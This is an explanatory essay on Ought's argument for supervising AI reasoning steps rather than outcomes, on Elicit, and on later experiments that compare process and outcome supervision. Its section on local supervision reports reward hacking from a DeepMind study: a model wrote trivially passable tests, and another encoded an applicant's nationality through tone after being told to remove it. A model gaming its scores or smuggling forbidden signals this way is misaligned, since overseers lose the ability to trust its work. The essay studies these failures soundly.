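# Ought's case for process-based machine learning and Elicit as its test

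## Ought and the question it set out to answer

Ought was a nonprofit machine learning lab that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded in 2017 and later led with Jungwon Byun. It worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and focused on a limit in how these systems learn. Machine learning needs a score that shows how good a result is, but many of the questions people most want help with, such as what a policy will do over thirty years, have no such score.

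In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the lab's answer in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They argued for process-based systems, which consist of steps that people can understand and judge one by one, over outcome-based systems, whose parts a training program adjusts together according to how good the final result is. A companion post, *Elicit*, described a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers, which the lab was building in the process-based way. The lab wanted Elicit to be useful to researchers and to teach the field something about how to build safe AI. Stuhlmüller and Byun considered it still undecided whether process-based or outcome-based systems would become more powerful.

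### Training on a score

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. A text, an image or a board position goes in as numbers, and other numbers come out that stand for a word, a label or a move. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The designers therefore supply examples and a formula, the loss, that measures how far each output falls from what they wanted. For every weight *w*, calculus gives the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

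new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times, without anyone deciding what any particular weight is for. This method is called gradient descent.

End-to-end training applies the same procedure to a system with several parts, adjusting all of them at once to improve a single score for the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate this with MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games to learn from or hand-coded rules. MuZero has a representation network that turns what it observes into an internal state, a dynamics network that turns a state and a move into the next state, and a prediction network that estimates from a state how good the position is and which move to make. The training rewards all three networks jointly for leading to good moves and for agreeing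 with one another. It does not require the internal states to mean anything to a person who inspects them, even though the dynamics network looks like a model of the game. The networks' names describe what the designers intended each part to do, which may not be what it does after training.

Ought conceded in the post that training end to end can almost always improve results on any single measure. But it worried about what such training does to a system's parts, and about tasks for which nobody has a good measure.

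### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Language models, which are neural networks that predict text, made Elicit possible. The best known in early 2022 was GPT-3, which OpenAI released on June 11, 2020. Byun and Stuhlmüller explain how it works in an essay for the OECD. Given the words "The dog chased the", GPT-3 gives "cat" a 12% probability of being the next word, "man" 6% and "car" 5%. In training, the model works through a huge amount of web text a few characters at a time, and whenever it predicts wrongly, the training program changes the model's weights to make the correct continuation more likely.

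Many tasks can be done by predicting text. Byun and Stuhlmüller give the example of finding a word from its definition. The user types two definitions, each followed by the right word ("Ratio", "Fungible"), and then a third definition, of a person or thing that precipitates a change. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with nonsense, while its successor GPT-3, with 175 billion, answered "Catalyst", though nobody had trained it for this task. GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions and do arithmetic with three-digit numbers. The error of such models had so far fallen smoothly as developers added computing power, data and parameters, so Ought had reason to plan for better models.

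GPT-3 was much weaker as a source of knowledge. A researcher who asked it a question directly got a coherent answer with no references, some of it possibly invented, and had no way to tell which parts. The same essay warned that models of this kind might never help much with research, which depends so much on weighing arguments and evidence. Even when Ought gave GPT-3 the abstract of a paper and asked for a one-sentence answer to a researcher's question, the answer sometimes made claims that the abstract did not support. The lab called this "capable but unaligned", reasoning that GPT-3 could have copied the most relevant sentence word for word. That diagnosis rests more on the lab's confidence in the model's ability than on a test of it, since picking the relevant sentence takes some understanding.

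### Questions without quick feedback

Stuhlmüller had identified the underlying problem well before GPT-3. After a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT, he became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where he wanted to build tools that help people reason. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview with both founders, he said that universities made it hard to hire good engineers and tied all work to publishing the next paper. A startup seemed premature because the technology for putting reasoning into machines did not yet exist, so he started a nonprofit that could do research in the meantime.

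In a talk on the lab's work, Stuhlmüller introduced the problem by describing a choice between having laser eye surgery and continuing to wear glasses. Many experts could help, and perhaps some machine learning systems could too. He imagined that none of them cares about you and that each wants only the highest score you will give its answer. He then asked whether you could arrange the exchange so that they help you as much as an expert who did care. He admitted that real experts are not like this, but thought the scenario was a good place to start because it assumes so little about them.

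If you want to win at Go, raise a company's revenue or persuade someone to buy a book, you can simply look at the result and pay accordingly. Stuhlmüller contrasted these tasks with ones he called open-ended, such as designing a great board game, increasing the value a company creates for the world, or finding a book that will actually help its reader. Most of the work in these tasks is figuring out what success means. For other tasks, the results arrive too late. A donor who asks which cause to support may wait ten years or longer to see what the money did, and may still find the outcome hard to interpret.

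When results are no guide, people have to check the expert's reasoning, but they can't follow all of it because they delegated the question to someone who knows more than they do. Ought wanted to solve this problem. Existing machine learning avoided it by training on easily measured proxies, such as the time a user spends on a news feed instead of the feed's value to that user. When he spoke, Stuhlmüller thought the damage from this was modest, but he expected the gap between the proxies and what people care about to grow.

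### Factored cognition

Ought's approach starts from the observation that people can easily judge answers to some questions without knowing the subject. Someone without medical training can't tell which of two confident verdicts on eye surgery is better, but almost anyone can read ten Reddit posts and tell which of two answers correctly lists the factors they discuss. If the large question breaks down into enough small ones like this, good incentives for the small answers might produce good incentives for the large one.

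Factored cognition is the general hypothesis that complex reasoning can be done by combining small, separate pieces of reasoning. *Factored Cognition*, a page from Ought's later programming tutorial, describes the pieces as "small and mostly independent", and their independence matters as much as their size. For example, the task might be to find out whether a clinical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who got the real treatment. One subtask would be to decide whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. A person or model needs only the paragraph to do this, and a supervisor can check the answer in seconds. Splitting a task in this way is called task decomposition, and a model can also be asked to decide how to split it.

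The idea came from iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. The process begins with an AI assistant that can answer only easy questions. A person with many copies of it splits a harder question into easy ones, hands them out, and combines the answers, so the group can answer questions that no single copy could. A new assistant is then trained to imitate the group's answers, the person gets copies of that one, and the process repeats. Training requires no data on how decisions turned out in the world, because each new assistant learns from the group's work in the previous round. But the method depends on splitting hard questions into pieces that a worker can handle without seeing the whole, and amplification stops at any kind of thinking that can't be split this way.

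Ought set out to answer that question, and Christiano was close to the lab from the beginning. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) records a grant of $525,000 for research on "deliberation and amplification". Christiano made a separate grant. Two more grants from the foundation, in 2019 and 2020, brought its total to about $3.1 million. Part of the foundation's stated case in 2018 was that Christiano was excited about Ought's plan and that it trusted his judgment. He was one of the foundation's technical advisors and also sat on Ought's board, so the early funding is not much of an independent endorsement of the idea.

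### From experiments with people to Elicit

The models of 2018 and 2019 could not do the small pieces of reasoning, so Ought used people instead. Byun, who joined in 2019 from the lending company Upstart, told Latent Space that participants stood in for AI systems far more capable than their supervisors. One person read a long text, and another, who saw only a little of it, had to judge the first person's work.

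In his talk, Stuhlmüller gives an example based on a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice mixed with wood pulp. The judge, who had not read the article, saw two plausible answers to the question of whether the project could have worked: that the approach had fundamental flaws, and that it might have succeeded if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asked for the best argument on one side and was told that the television program *MythBusters* had proved that a boat of this material was possible. Further questions about the strength of that argument led to a choice between two quotations from the article, one of which showed that the program's makers had built a small boat but doubted that a carrier would work. Anyone can make that last choice, and it counts against the *MythBusters* argument, which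 in turn bears on the original question.

Ought called this factored evaluation because it breaks down the task of judging an answer. The lab had started by breaking down the task of writing one, and switched during 2019. Ought told one expert to be accurate and honest and the other to trick the judge. Only the deceiver's reward depended on the judge's choice. Stuhlmüller said that, for the time being, the lab relied on participants to do the right thing when asked to be honest. So the experiments tested whether a judge with little context could find the truth, but only partly tested the incentives the scheme was supposed to create. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week. *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, from January 2020, reports a related experiment in which each participant saw only one step of an argument. The method caught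 some of the bad arguments but not all.

Ought ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to judgmental forecasting, the practice of predicting events by weighing reasons instead of running a statistical model. The name Elicit dates from this period, when it referred to a tool for building, saving and sharing predictions that also alerted users when prediction markets moved (Ought, 2020). Users did most of the work, and Ought planned for software to take over more and more of the reasoning. Forecasting seemed a good way to test unproven methods such as factored cognition. A system that imitates human forecasters can at best match them, and Ought expected to need such methods to do better.

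The forecasting work persuaded the team that the research behind forecasts was usually what limited them, and that better forecasting software would not fix this. In December 2020 Byun invited readers of the forum LessWrong to test a research assistant based on GPT-3, and at the start of 2021 the lab decided to build a product. Her reason was partly impatience, because published research, she told Latent Space, helps no one until somebody else puts it into a product. Stuhlmüller saw less of a break from the lab's earlier work, saying it could have run the same experiments on the models if they had been available in 2017. By April 2022 Ought had eight people, funders including Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, and no project other than Elicit (Ought, 2022). It spun Elicit off as a company in 2023.

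### The posts of April 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun signed both *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* and *Elicit: Language Models as Research Assistants*. LessWrong's *Ought* index dates the first post to April 5, 2022 and the second to April 9, though the copy of the first on Ought's own site is dated April 6. The first post explains the lab's general view of machine learning. The second reports on a year of work on Elicit and lays out plans for the years after.

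"There are almost no new ideas here," the authors wrote near the top of the first post, and they credited anything new mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. They described the post as a reframing of known difficulties with outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. Uesato had commented on a draft, and later in 2022 he was the lead author of a paper that compared feedback on process with feedback on outcomes for solving math word problems, so the distinction was in use at a large lab as well as a small nonprofit. When Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote about process-based supervision that August, he cited Ought's post but, as *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes, said he had got the idea mainly from Christiano.

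Ought's own contribution was to commit a whole organization to the idea and test it on real researchers' needs. The second post's criteria for success include Elicit becoming "a scalable ML system based on human-understandable task decompositions" and greatly increasing the amount of good reasoning in the world.

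## What Ought meant by process-based and outcome-based systems

Ought defined process-based systems as those built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems as those built on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results". It treated these as the ends of a spectrum and expected most real systems to fall in between.

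Supervision here means the information that designers, or a training program, use to decide whether a part of a system is good or needs changing. In an outcome-based system, that information is how well the whole system works when someone tries it. Gradient descent works this way, as does a search for the best network layout that tests each candidate on data held back from training. When nobody can try the system, the main alternative is to ask whether it is built the right way. One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and would unfold according to a well-understood plan. Another is the dating of the first stone tools. Archaeologists can't go back and check the date, so they reason from the tools to the sediment around them, and from iron-bearing minerals in the sediment to the state of the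 earth's magnetic field when the layer formed.

### Two conditions in one definition

Under Ought's definition, a person can understand the steps of a process-based system, and someone judges each step on whether it does its own job well. The second condition can be called local supervision, since Ought wrote of optimizing each component for its "local role". The two conditions usually go together because it is hard to judge a step you don't understand, but a system can meet either one without the other.

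Neural module networks have understandable steps, but researchers usually train them without local supervision. Such a network might have to judge whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of two photographs. It follows a short program that finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Anyone can read the program, and each operation has its own neural module. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules did what their names suggested. Experts marked what each module should have picked out in 536 examples. The most flexible network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 for agreement with the experts, out of a possible 0.89. In one example, the "find" module missed a dog because it was also doing the filtering.

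The researchers then trained the "find" and "filter" modules directly on labeled objects, gave each module only the words it needed, and used a counting module that couldn't perform the other modules' tasks. Agreement rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%. On a second task, answering questions about a text, training some modules on direct labels made the steps more faithful and the answers very slightly better. A module's readable name is therefore weak evidence of what it does if the module was trained only on final answers.

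The reverse case is local supervision of steps that nobody can follow. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives an example when explaining what Holden Karnofsky meant by the term. An AI brainstorms for five hours, cut off from the internet and from people, and then proposes sending an email. An auditor judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses only that judgment. Nobody can see what happens during the five hours, yet Karnofsky's definition covers the scheme. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* suggests that Ought's version depends instead on limiting how much opaque processing a system does. That reading fits Ought's post, which lists limits on "black-box compute" among the benefits of decomposition.

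Giving every step a score doesn't by itself make supervision local. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the training favors an action for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow it:

ordinary training maximizes *r*ᵢ + expected (*γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, dropped the terms after *r*ᵢ and instead let an overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness count toward *r*ᵢ. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one score for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, the second score influenced how the model wrote tests, and the model learned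 to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It did not learn to do this when the researchers kept the same scores but trained each step only on its own score. The model was still a single opaque network, so this was local supervision without Ought's kind of decomposition.

### Why MuZero counts as outcome-based

MuZero seems to contain a model of the game's rules, but its training objective shows why Ought put it at the outcome-based end. The representation network *h* turns the observations so far into a hidden state *s*⁰. For each imagined move *a*ᵏ, the dynamics network *g* produces a predicted reward *r*ᵏ and a new hidden state, and the prediction network *f* reads off a choice of move *p*ᵏ and a value *v*ᵏ, its estimate of how good the position is:

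*s*⁰ = *h*(observations)

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce one sum:

loss = Σₖ [error in *r*ᵏ + error in *v*ᵏ + error in *p*ᵏ] + a penalty on large weights

No term in this sum compares *s*ᵏ with the real board after *k* moves, so the hidden state can be anything that yields good predictions of rewards, values and moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and that the agent may invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

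Later experiments suggest that this freedom makes the learned model less faithful to the environment. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes adding a term that rewards MuZero for reconstructing what it would observe. The model became more faithful, but planning played much the same role as before. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that the ordinary version is poor at evaluating ways of playing that are new to it, whereas a true model of the rules would work for any way of playing. MuZero still plays very well, partly because its search favors moves for which the model is more accurate.

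### The iron-supplement review

Ought's model case of a process is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Ought proposed roughly these steps:

1. Clarify the question. What kind of iron and what kind of supplement, for what benefit, and how will the answer decide whether to take it?
2. Search for candidate papers, using the question and related terms.
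3. For each study, ask whether it addresses this question or a close one, in people similar to the reader. Ask whether it is a randomized controlled trial, or a meta-analysis that combines such trials. Ask whether the risk of bias is acceptable and whether there are glaring criticisms of the method.
4. Throw out every study that fails any of these questions.
5. If some studies remain, write a summary that explains the evidence they report. If none do, relax the question and return to the search.

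A supervisor can check most of these steps without knowing whether iron supplements work. They can usually tell from a paper's methods section whether the trial was randomized, and from a list of the participants' ages and conditions whether they resemble the reader. Confidence in the answer comes from the steps and how they fit together.

The example is weakest in how its steps fit together. If the reader keeps relaxing the question until some study qualifies, the summary may describe people very different from the reader, even if every step was carried out faithfully. Ought conceded that this was "far from a great process". Someone has to judge the overall procedure as well as the individual steps, which are easier to judge.

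Splitting up a review this way also lets people train a model to do it, because they can demonstrate each short task or give feedback on it.

### Three systems, each built three ways

Ought illustrated the spectrum with a search engine, a question-answering system and a business adviser.

An outcome-based search engine turns documents and queries into lists of numbers and retrieves the documents whose numbers best match the query. Users' ratings of the results train the whole matching system. A process-based engine starts from an ideal procedure for judging a result. The procedure breaks the question of whether a page is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and a small network learns to answer each of them quickly. An intermediate engine follows this procedure but uses users' ratings to decide how much weight each answer gets.

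For question answering, the outcome-based design is a single network that learns to map questions to answers. The process-based design has three networks, trained separately on human demonstrations or feedback. One turns a question into web searches, another turns search results into relevant extracts, and the last turns a long answer into a short one. Ought's in-between version keeps this structure but learns whatever searches lead to highly rated final answers, rather than imitating human searches. Ought named OpenAI's WebGPT as an example.

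That description of WebGPT is only partly right. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. They recorded people using this browser to answer about 6,000 questions and trained the model to issue the same commands, including the searches. They also trained a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of finished answers. The largest system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

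The team also tried reinforcement learning on the predicted ratings, which comes closer to what Ought described. It added little once the system was choosing among many answers, so they left it out of the main models. WebGPT still belongs in the middle of the spectrum, but for a different reason. Its main models learned their steps from people and used judgments of final answers only to choose which complete attempt to keep.

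An outcome-based business adviser would be a network like MuZero that learns to make trades, launch products and hire people from the returns that follow. It would favor actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. The in-between adviser does the same, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good. Ought didn't specify any subtasks for the decision, so the process-based adviser relies heavily on local supervision and is closer to Karnofsky's scheme than the iron-supplement review is.

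### Hard cases for the definition

A reader who commented on the post wondered whether fine-tuned models, meaning models that have been trained further, have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. Ought explicitly allowed human feedback on subtasks, so the answer depends on what the raters look at. For example, developers might use human ratings to fine-tune a model to pick relevant extracts from papers. The supervision is local if the raters read each extract and judge its relevance, but outcome-based if they wait to see whether the final summary turns out well.

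Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can matter in practice. In another of their experiments, a model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In one version, the score for the rewriting depended on how well a second, unchanging model made the decision from that text. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for people who supervise research. An overseer who approves experiments for statistically significant results recreates the pressure that produces false discoveries, while one who checks only whether researchers followed their registered plan may be too strict for them to discover anything.

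Fitting a few weights to user scores, as in the in-between search engine, is less troubling. Ought thought that small amounts of outcome-based optimization would be acceptable in largely process-based systems. But which weights are fitted matters more than how many. If user scores change only how much the author's expertise counts, the expertise network still estimates expertise, and a person can still check it. The network may start to measure something else, much as the "find" module did, if training also adjusts it to raise user scores.

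The definition is harder to apply when a step is itself a large opaque model. Ought admitted that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the numbers in each layer to whatever makes the whole network work. A process-based system made of neural networks is therefore outcome-based inside its steps. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* raises this as an objection and calls the label "almost a shell game", because a printed step is part of a visible process but also the outcome of whatever hidden thinking came before it.

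Ought would have to reply that the difference is one of degree. It wanted to reduce opaque computation and unreadable intermediate results, but set no threshold for either. Farquhar and colleagues offer a more usable rule, which is to make each step the largest unit that its overseers can evaluate accurately. GPT-3 meets this rule when it classifies whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, but would break it by reading a hundred papers and returning only a verdict. Reasoning models are hard to classify because they generate long stretches of reasoning before each answer, and the rule depends on how much people must take on trust between checks.

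The last hard case is a system that writes its own decomposition. Ought welcomed this as a way to handle more tasks, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all", and a person can demonstrate good plans or give feedback on proposed ones. A planner that instead learns from how well its plans turn out belongs with WebGPT's searches in Ought's classification, however readable the plans are. But even a planner trained on demonstrations or feedback is difficult to supervise. Judging a plan requires more than reading a single paragraph, which is enough to settle the placebo question. The supervisor has to understand the whole question well enough to tell whether the plan's pieces would add up to an answer.

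### How the words came to mean something narrower

Within a year or so, researchers were using Ought's vocabulary mainly for a way of grading mathematics. In this sense, process supervision means marking each line of a language model's solution. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines it as feedback on each step in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) still uses the term this way. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French center, combines the two meanings. It repeats Ought's phrase about human-understandable task decompositions and contrasts this approach with marking a math problem by its answer alone.

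Two experiments did most to establish the narrower meaning. The earlier one was DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which credited Ought's post for the framing. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school math problems. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, while in the outcome-based version it wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer.

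The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among solutions. One learned from whether the final answer was right, and the other from people's marks of the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. At test time the language model generated 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers counted how many final answers were wrong and how many of the solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step.

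| How the language model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
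| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Process-based and outcome-based learning led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but outcome-based learning needed far less human writing. Learning from final answers alone led to more faulty reasoning behind right answers, though the human raters disagreed so much that the figures in the last column are rough. Unexpectedly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed with the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can contribute more to a good rating.

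Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4, harder problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

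Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller test in which only the form of supervision varied. To save human labor, they used the large step-trained model to supply the labels. Step supervision gave clearly better results at every amount of data. The trend also suggested that a small amount of step supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. This may explain why the DeepMind team, which had far fewer step labels, found that the two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers.

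Lightman and colleagues cited Ought's post for the view that process supervision is safer because it rewards good reasoning directly. But neither experiment tested the kind of system Ought had proposed. In both, one model wrote the whole solution with the problem and all its earlier lines in view, rather than separate workers handling separate subtasks. Uesato and colleagues also pointed out that the written steps need not match the reasoning inside the network, except in strictly modular systems. Lightman's team at OpenAI supervised only the reward model and chose not to use it to further train the model that wrote the solutions.

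Both experiments also relied on known answers, which Ought's hardest questions lack. DeepMind's annotators saw a reference solution while they marked the steps, and OpenAI's saw the correct final answer. OpenAI also used final answers to choose which solutions to label, mostly giving annotators convincing solutions that had reached wrong answers. An equivalent test of Ought's proposal would need people to judge steps toward an answer that nobody could look up.

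## The argument that some tasks have no outcomes to train on

Ought expected machine learning to get good first at tasks with quick feedback. The examples it gave in 2022 were keeping people engaged with videos and posts, persuading them in short conversations, developing physical technologies such as new toxic molecules, and predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. Ought wanted AI to help instead with predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, with policy and planning, and with research on AI alignment. It used the term "differential capabilities" for making AI better at some tasks relative to others. Ought cared about this because people would need good policy and planning to cope with AI itself.

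The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For some of the most important tasks, data on outcomes arrives late, costs a great deal or never arrives.
2. Training on outcomes therefore makes AI better at tasks with fast, cheap feedback than at these.
3. People can reduce long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own, and can demonstrate or judge the short ones.
4. So AI needs supervision of its process to do the important long tasks well.

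If the premises are true, supervising process should at least help. Ought made a stronger claim about a future in which AI systems make most decisions. It wrote that people who know only how to build outcome-based systems will either be unable to use AI for most tasks they care about or will have highly effective systems pursuing flawed objectives. This claim also requires that nothing else can substitute for the missing outcomes, a premise Ought did not state explicitly.

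### Outcomes that come late, cost too much or stay undefined

A hard-to-verify task is one whose result nobody can check quickly and reliably, and tasks can be hard to verify for quite different reasons. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposed that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

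A task that lacks any of these is hard to verify, but the remedy depends on which one it lacks. Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Other checks are expensive, such as running a full-scale experiment, and a rich company can pay for some of them. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates both kinds from tasks whose goal is unclear, where more time or money doesn't help much.

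Ought's examples lack outcome data for different reasons. A forecast about 2056 will have a clear outcome only in 2056. Developers can train on forecasts that resolve within weeks, but it is an open question whether skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. The problem is much deeper for AI policy, because nobody can rerun history to see what a different law would have done, and people disagree about what success would look like.

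Some tasks may also look uncheckable only because current models are so bad at them. Suppose graders score attempts to reproduce a published experiment against a list of requirements. If every attempt fails early, they all get about the same low mark, and there are no better attempts for training to reinforce. Once a model can produce half-working attempts, graders can use the same list to tell better ones from worse ones. People who try each new model on research ideas and record only "not good enough" could miss years of steady improvement. The argument is persuasive for work where somebody can write the list, but less so for the forecast about 2056, because nobody can now write down what a correct one must contain.

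### How uneven progress has been

In April 2026 Stuhlmüller returned to the subject in an investor update, published as Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026). He wrote that AI had "an extremely jagged capabilities profile" and was advancing much faster on tasks that are easy to verify and need no new ideas. An agent searching a large codebase for security holes can test whether each one works, and an agent copying an existing program can compare the two programs' outputs. He said Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos, made things up much less often than its predecessors but was still weak at calibration, at telling correlation from causation, and at judging which strategies would work where it couldn't easily check. He expected the next generation to be somewhat, but not radically, better at these things.

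People with nothing to sell have found much the same as this account, which Elicit's investors have reason to like because the company sells a remedy. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post for the AI safety lab Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated AI models' time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he put it somewhere between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on the mixed set of tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whereas he had expected a factor of about four.

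Greenblatt's explanation differs from Ought's. When a task is easy to check, the developer can train the model on the results of the check, and the model can also use the check while working, for example by writing tests and fixing its program until it passes. Greenblatt therefore distinguished three kinds of task: those a model can check for itself, those only the developer can check, during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thought the gap in models' performance between the first kind and the other two was much larger than the gap between the second and the third. If so, most of the unevenness comes from whether a model can notice its own mistakes as it works, and a lack of outcomes to train on accounts for a smaller part.

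Ought was also wrong about which tasks could be trained on outcomes. It had contrasted long-horizon tasks with short-horizon ones, but length turned out not to be the barrier. In Greenblatt's trials, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on software projects that would take people years. Programming and mathematics, where training on checkable answers has achieved the most, were not among Ought's examples of tasks with fast feedback. By 2026 Stuhlmüller was sorting tasks by how hard they are to verify.

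With that correction, the prediction of uneven progress has held up well. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. On one of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

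It is much less certain whether AI is catching up on hard-to-verify work, partly because few people have measured it. *Benchmarking Real Work* says that existing evaluations contain too few such tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the usual benchmark of short, text-only, easily graded tasks obsolete. Everyday impressions are not a safe substitute for measurement. Greenblatt warned in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality, especially where it is hard to check. The usability researcher Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, takes the optimistic view that AI improves just as fast on hard-to-verify work but starts later.

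This disagreement matters for forecasts of AI progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research with two kinds of judgment. One is about which small experiments will still work at large scale, which developers can test. The other is about whether a measured gain is worth anything in the real world, which is much harder to test. The model predicted AI that outperforms top experts by June 2027 if both kinds improve equally fast, and by February 2029 if judgment about real-world value improves at a sixth of that speed.

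### Whether something else can replace the outcomes

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has written that when the results of a task cannot be checked, a model's ability at it must come from generalization or from weaker means such as imitation. Generalization would be the simplest way around Ought's argument, because developers could train models on mathematics and code, and the models' judgment would improve as a result.

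Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a modest version of this hope. They trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with the known correct answer. In others, a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The last two columns show how often another language model preferred the trained model's replies to those of a reference model in open-ended conversation.

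| Training | Math problems (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math prompts, answers checked by rule | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics also improved conversation, producing about 45% of the best run's gain on one conversation test and about 70% on the other. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many fields, still fell short of the best run, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% on the two tests. Using a judge that could score conversation directly closed the gap.

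This result is awkward for Ought's stronger claim. The reward model scored only finished replies, so the best run used supervision of final results in a domain with no correct answers. It worked because people can read a reply and say whether they like it, but nobody can judge a thirty-year forecast that way. The models were also small and the conversations short, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much training on code improves a large model's judgment about policy. Greenblatt's impression, in the Redwood Research post on software tasks, was that judgment does not carry over well between domains. He thought it improved mainly through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which he guessed was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. On that view, AI is still getting better at hard-to-verify tasks, but more slowly than at other tasks.

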